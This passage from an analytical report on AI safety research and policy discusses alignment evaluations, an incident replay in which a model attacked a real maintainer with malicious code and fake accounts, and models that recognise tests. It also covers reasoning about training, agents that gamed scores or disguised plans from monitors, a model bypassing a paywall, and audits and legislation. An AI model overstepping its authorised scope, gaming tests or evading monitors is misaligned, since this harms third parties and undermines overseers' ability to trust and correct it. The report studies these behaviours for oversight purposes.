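A broader automated audit used situations unlike the three scenarios, and the model trained on advice did best. Training on close copies of the scenarios improved the test score without reducing misconduct in the audit. If a developer had used only such copies, the test would have stopped revealing the problem while most of it remained.

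In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two of the company's smaller model classes. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

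### An incident replayed

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

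Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulator with no internet access. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

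After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It kept attacking anyway, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

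Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

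The researchers suspect that the model was trying to finish its assigned task, although they say this is hard to establish. If so, the incident was misalignment but not scheming, because the model had no hidden aim. The incident still suggests that a near-human system could do serious harm without a hidden aim.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

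| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

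A model's reasons for stopping matter as much as its score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer in the table, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

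Opus 5.5 attempted no attack in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, its true attack rate is probably below 1%. But if it had recognised nine tenths of the runs as tests, only 30 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and a model with a true attack rate of nearly 10% could attempt no attack in 30 runs.

Believing that the environment is fake can also make misconduct more frequent, because a model may do things to a simulated person that it would not do to a real one. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the simulator was fabricating the results of its actions, so the 32% figure may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about a real person.

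Making tests more realistic is one way forward. For a study of sabotage, Souly and colleagues built a setting whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Asking what a model believes about its situation may not be enough. OpenAI found that, after heavy training on capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to say whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. A model may also recognise the test but guess wrongly which behaviour earns the reward.

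Models may also reason about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research found examples in transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could, through training, make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments did not mention training.

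In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, so that training doesn't change those aims. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit of reasoning this way came from reasoning about tests and rewards during training. Their finding shows that such reasoning can appear without prompting, but not that GLM-5.3 has a hidden aim.

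Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to decide which part of training to change.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger AI

Wentworth expects most findings about current models to stop holding well before superintelligence. In his thought experiment, a model's reasoning comes to resemble the records of a whole society, so a researcher who found talk of deception in it would learn little about whether the system was dangerous.

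This is a serious problem for studies that rely on a model's written reasoning, as the AISI and Apollo studies do. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without that reasoning. Wentworth's example matters less for tests that count actions, because a researcher can see whether a model sent malicious code without reading its reasoning. But those tests work best when the model doesn't recognise them, and models already seem to be recognising tests more often.

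Shah responds to such worries by arguing that methods only have to carry over in one step from AIs that cannot take over the world to AIs that can. He considers this gap much smaller than the one between Google's Gemini 3 and superintelligence. Until AIs can take over the world, researchers can revise their methods with each new model, and a mistake need not be fatal.

That is a good reply to anyone who compares only the two ends of the process, but the gap between the last model that cannot take over and the first that can may be harder to cross than its size suggests. Nobody knows which models those will be. As Shah points out, an AI with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so the change that matters most might not show up in earlier tests. His approach also needs enough time between models to learn from each one, and he accepts that progress could become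 very fast once AI does much of the research.

He doesn't treat the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about stronger ones either. He worries about systems whose arguments people cannot follow, and current models are mostly not like that. So he and Wentworth agree that a good score today is little evidence about superintelligence, but they disagree about whether people can keep improving their methods quickly enough as the systems change.

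The 2026 results cover much smaller steps and are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice carried over to agents facing dilemmas of their own, but training on close copies of the test carried over poorly. In the AISI study of successive models, attempted attacks rose from 0% in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's reasoning about practical obstacles was a better warning of this rise than its score.

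Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, after Anthropic had begun using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on its production models. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with them, the benefits did not extend reliably to long and difficult hacking tasks. AISI also suspects that the model's alignment training worked better for direct questions than for long tasks. These cases suggest that an explanation of why a model misbehaves carries over to other models better than a measurement of how often it does so, though the sample is small.

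### Criteria for choosing an experiment

A funder should ask what each possible result of an experiment would change. A developer might change a release decision because of a capability test, or train its next model differently because of a training experiment. If no result would change what anyone does, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

Persuading people can be a legitimate reason to run an experiment. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. A funder should judge such an experiment by whether it reaches that audience, and should not treat its result as an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Demonstrations of misconduct may persuade less than their designers hope. Shah recalls that when Google DeepMind surveyed its researchers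 about what had changed their minds on safety, nearly all named an advance in capabilities.

Any project that tries to make a bad behaviour rarer should measure the result in situations unlike the training data and report how often the model suspected a test. If the model suspected one in most runs, a low rate of misconduct is weak evidence of success, though a high rate is still a concern.

Limited access restricts what outsiders can learn about a model. AISI could test the finished models, but it could not confirm its theory that training had rewarded motivated reasoning, because it lacked information about how the companies had trained them. A funder who wants an outside group to explain why a model behaves as it does should first find out whether the developer will share its training records. If it won't, the group may learn more from models whose weights anyone can download and train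 further.

For someone unsure which stage is more dangerous, the most useful experiments test whether a method still works on a stronger model. Researchers could develop a method on one generation of models, then apply it unchanged to the next. A developer could start now, since several generations already exist. Repeated success would be a reason to raise k and to expect more late-stage benefit from early work. If the method failed on the first new generation, even people who hold the early-risk view should set money aside to repeat the work for each new model.

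## Rules for companies whose AI does AI research

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model doesn't cover the months when only the company can use it. On the early-risk view, those months may be the most dangerous, because staff give the new model wide permissions and use it to develop its successor. A scheming model could corrupt that successor before anyone outside the company had used either.

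Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. If this went far enough, it would become *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but could come before most institutions are ready.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes an extreme version, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Forethought doubts that people should plan mainly for this, because current systems already seem close to causing large changes and technology rarely jumps. But outsiders can miss an acceleration even without a sudden breakthrough. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at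 Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend when the company's unreleased models are included.

### Measuring the speed-up

Measuring how much AI accelerates research can show whether safety work and outside oversight are about to fall behind. The company has to do this itself because nobody else has the data, but the easy ways to measure the acceleration are poor.

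One way to assess AI's effect on a company's research is to survey staff. Anthropic did so for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. Staff answers can also be far off. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a reported fourfold productivity gain and guesses, with low confidence, that AI had made staff work only about 1.55 times as fast.

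Trials that compare work done with and without AI have the opposite problem. When METR (2026) surveyed the developers in its trial, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and probably understated the effect.

Companies can also measure how much code they merge. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good as before and no wordier. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

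These numbers also differ because they measure different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them c and m. If c stays the same and total growth doubles, methods must improve at a rate of 2(c + m) − c, which is 2 + c/m times the old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as methods and the same amount, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not account for all of the speed-up.
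2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. With no extra compute, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up grows over time. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that it is now around tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

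A law that required action once AI made research "twice as fast" would have to define how to measure the speedup, because the same company could score 2 on one scale and 10 on another.

### Reporting on internal use

A report on internal use describes what a company lets its models do, how it monitors them and how large it thinks the risk is. It can reveal that the company relies on models it cannot supervise. Because the company writes the report itself, someone with the power to question the company has to read it.

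Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how such a report can fail without containing anything plainly false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

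The difference mattered because Anthropic's own policy treated the acceleration as dramatic at a level of 2. An outsider learned how close the company was to that level only because METR had read both versions.

### An audit with access to internal data

An outside auditor can check a company's claims against its records and look for things the company didn't think to report. The company has to give the auditor access to those records, and someone has to employ people who can interpret them. The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

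METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

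METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

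AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the estimate covers only tasks with clear success criteria, and METR is unsure how far it applies to real-world work.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

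Readers can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the matter.

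Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill can't insist on such a check, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Even so, the arrangement was better than the previous one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR access similar to an employee's and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

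Audits can also test safeguards directly. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents, as Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

### Protecting weights and reporting incidents

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies can protect them by restricting who has access, logging every use and limiting how much data can leave the network. If the weights took up a terabyte and only one gigabyte a day could leave without an explanation, a thief would need almost three years to get them out. The same limit would hinder a model trying to copy itself to outside computers.

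Preventing escape would do nothing about a misaligned model that stays inside the laboratory. Cotton-Barratt's hidden parasite uses the laboratory's own resources, so it does not need to escape. Detecting such a model requires monitoring how it uses its legitimate permissions.

Incident reporting covers what the other safeguards miss. It requires the company to notice an incident and report it to an authority that can warn others or demand changes. Bot Mutiny describes a small example from internal use at Anthropic. During a statistics project, Claude requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. Collecting several such cases from different companies could reveal a common fault in training.

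The legal definition of an incident can leave out cases that matter when AI does AI research. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, counts stolen weights and loss of control over a model as incidents only if they cause death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring outside a test, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Early scheming might meet that definition, but the company would have to detect it first.

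### Anthropic's threshold

A threshold requires the developer to act once AI accelerates research by a set amount, for example by restricting what its models may do unsupervised, inviting an outside review or delaying the next training run. Without a threshold, each new measurement can lead to an argument about whether it is high enough to matter.

Anthropic set a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

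In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

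Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 already met it. The review also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two findings are consistent, because models should reach an early-warning threshold before they become dangerous.

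METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that waits for proof that it has passed the threshold of 2 could wait a long time while the acceleration continues. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and require the safeguards unless the company can show that it is below the threshold. That would sometimes impose them too early, but imposing them too late seems worse.

A company can also rewrite its own policy. Shah told 80,000 Hours that public commitments don't really bind AI companies, and noted that Anthropic had removed strong promises that were in earlier versions of its policy. He thinks Anthropic was right to remove them, because the best safety measures change. For instance, a few years ago people wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Many would now filter that research out of the training data, partly so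 that a misaligned model knows less about the safeguards against it. A law could allow for such changes by specifying who decides whether a company has crossed a threshold and how soon the company must respond, while leaving the technical response open to revision.

### Law and commitments in December 2026

The federal commitments are voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

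Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Limit for early-stage risk |
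|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | a federal regulator and evaluations | sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | government approval before the release of an advanced model | approval may come after months of internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | most measures would take 18 months to start |

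The SAFE AI Act fits the early-risk view best, but its 18-month delay is a serious drawback. If other companies are accelerating as much as METR thinks Anthropic is, those 18 months would bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as three years used to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so their value depends on whether the state has staff who can question them.

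New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only for the company's own research. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. METR's guide for laboratory staff compares the New York, California and EU rules with Illinois's SB 315.

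### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

Cost is a weak objection to audits. METR's audit took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Four such audits a year at each of the six companies would occupy about 13 people. Paying them would cost companies of this size very little, though people with the right skills are scarce and safety research needs them too.

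Secrecy is a harder problem. Shah worries that an outside evaluator may protect information less well than Google does, and that leaked research methods could help competitors catch up. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its paid access to public models, and in May someone tried and failed to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

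Keeping the data on the company's own machines would reduce this risk. Legislators could also see more than the public does. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. This would help with decisions about Anthropic, but outside researchers still couldn't check the reasoning.

An audit may also reassure people without informing them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors apply established standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If training has taught a model to game alignment tests, the company can report good results, and an auditor can certify them without establishing that the model is safe.

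METR reported publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company might have crossed its threshold in July without saying so. These findings were useful even though METR could not measure the risk of catastrophe. Audits are most trustworthy when they check specific claims like these and disclose what the auditor could not see, while a general certificate of safety would deserve much less trust.

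Shah's doubts about testing models just before public release are a reason to test them earlier, before staff give them wide permissions. He favours outside evaluators who study a company in detail for a long time and then publish a report, probably with some redactions. METR's assessment is close to this, and it shows how much redactions can remove.

### If the danger comes later

Most of these instruments keep some value on the late-risk view, but for different reasons. Measurements of the speed-up indicate how long people have before superintelligence. Securing model weights would no longer contain a system far more capable than its guards, but it could still stop a rival from stealing the weights and taking the lead, which would leave less time for safety work. Auditors who already know a company's compute and training records would be well placed to check whether it was obeying a limit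 on further development.

Incident reports lose the most usefulness for superintelligence, because people can learn only from failures they survive, and they might not survive a superintelligence's first serious failure. Reports about weaker systems could still persuade governments to act in time.

Wentworth doubts that companies will seriously pursue the research that would make superintelligence safe, which makes the check that Anthropic dropped especially important. Figures on how a company divides its compute would show whether any of it went to that research. An auditor who shared this doubt would also need to read the research, because the figures would not show whether it was any good.

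## Having AI systems do alignment research

A leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, which Wentworth criticises, is to have each generation of AI help align the next. It would begin with agents that can write code and run experiments. People would first make sure that these agents were not scheming, then work with them to align a slightly more capable generation and collect evidence that it was safe to use. People would do a smaller share of the research with each generation, and might eventually hand it over entirely.

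Proponents hope that if each step is small, each generation of AI can solve the alignment problems of the next. Early transformative AI that did this well would greatly reduce late-stage risk, but AI that did it badly could increase that risk by making people confident in a system they should not have built.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts is a better goal than aligning superintelligence using only human labour. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this more modest system, and would then have fast, plentiful help with the remaining work. People might also be able to build it even if they could never align superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith adds that once AI labour accelerates capabilities research, safety research that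 still depends on human labour, which is slow and scarce, will probably fall behind.

The argument shows that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but not that people could tell when they had succeeded. Carlsmith spends most of the essay on that problem.

### Research that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number improved, such as a model's error rate in predicting text. In ordinary science they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and formal proofs correct many of their mistakes. In *conceptual research* they can't rely on experiments or proofs, and can only think and argue about the work. His examples include philosophy and forecasts of the far future, where experts disagree for a very long time.

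Conceptual research differs from ordinary science in how it can be checked, not in how original it is. Einstein's relativity was highly original, but it counts as ordinary science here because experiments could test its predictions. Much alignment research is also ordinary science, including most experiments on current models. The conceptual part includes identifying new threats, proposing methods that nobody can test yet, and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

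Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments or proofs can check. Companies want AI to do similar work in other sciences, so they will put effort into making it reliable. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed. He proposes doing a huge amount of this research and using it to make automated conceptual research safe.

Part of that work would test *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to extend people's ability to evaluate what AI produces. For example, two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. To test whether such methods work, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a debate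 between AI systems helps people find the mistakes they had missed.

Other experiments would study how a model's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well there, they have some evidence about level 3.

A scheming model would undermine that inference, because it could work honestly at level 2 and sabotage its work at level 3. It could also withhold good ideas, which is harder to notice than handing in bad ones. Carlsmith thinks the first suitable systems may well not scheme, and that people may be able to detect it if they do. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four leading models, which gives this hope some support. If that hope fails, Carlsmith would consider extracting research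 from schemers where people can check the results very strictly, but he finds the idea frightening and would want to stop as soon as possible.

He also expects that building expert-level AI researchers will take little new conceptual work, even though aligning superintelligence will take a lot. If he is wrong about the AI researchers, the plan becomes circular, because people would need their help to build them.

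### Nine agents and a problem with a score

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a test of this plan on an easy case, in which AI agents worked on an alignment problem with a single numerical score. In this problem, a weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labelled examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

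PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. In a hypothetical example, if the teacher gets 60% right, and the student gets 80% after training on correct labels but 70% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. They did worse when given a fixed workflow.

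The comparison with people makes the agents look better than they are. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions on the test data, which let them tune their methods to the test.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents ran pieces of code to check whether they worked, although the task was to learn this from the teacher. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers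 detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks to see whether they generalized. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

A method from the study then improved the result on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, by only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the original experiment, where the best method scored 0.97. The test therefore doesn't show how the best method would have done on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own judgement was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data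 they work with.

### Ten known failures

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, dealt with more realistic problems. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

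In response to the earlier gaming, the researchers required agents to submit a trained model instead of predictions and never showed them the test questions. Agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, and a monitoring model compared the description with the code. Another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, measured whether the improvement was general.

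On that hidden benchmark, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the gains did not carry over, much as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude on close copies of a test.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical safety research spent up to eight hours contributing 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after about six hours on average. But people could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Yueh-Han and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which is a fairer sign of the agents' independence.

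The methods behind these improvements may also have weakened the models' general abilities, but the study was too small to confirm this. The researchers checked for such damage and rejected any method that clearly caused it. Scores for following instructions still fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the check would reliably have caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

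Another experiment came close to a single step of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same type of audit that produced the final score.

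A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Yueh-Han and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the figure is a poor guide to what a more determined agent would get away with.

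### Choosing what to try

Both studies gave the agents a problem and a score. Researchers also need to choose worthwhile experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested these skills on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

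Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no similar acceleration.

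Most alignment research has no clear score, so a smaller experiment in the study is more relevant to it. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told models that a measure of success existed but not what it was. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the experts had seen the measure. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. This would be dangerous in safety research, where a lucky result could make a bad safeguard look effective.

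None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks may not require invention, in which case they cannot show whether models would supply the new ideas that alignment may need.

Models do much worse when only expert opinion can settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing, and each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

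The human figure is itself inflated, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and judgements that researchers felt sure of after discussing them. Before discussion, agreement was only 53%. A company training models to judge proposals would often have no agreed answer to train them on. In a forum post about *TASTE*, one of its creators says it is uncertain how far good judgement on checkable research will carry over to research that is hard to check.

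### Plausible answers to the wrong problem

Wentworth mainly worries that early AI will produce alignment research that looks sound but is wrong, which could happen even if the AI isn't scheming. He adds that a company's alignment team is more likely to accept such research because it will have worked only on much weaker systems.

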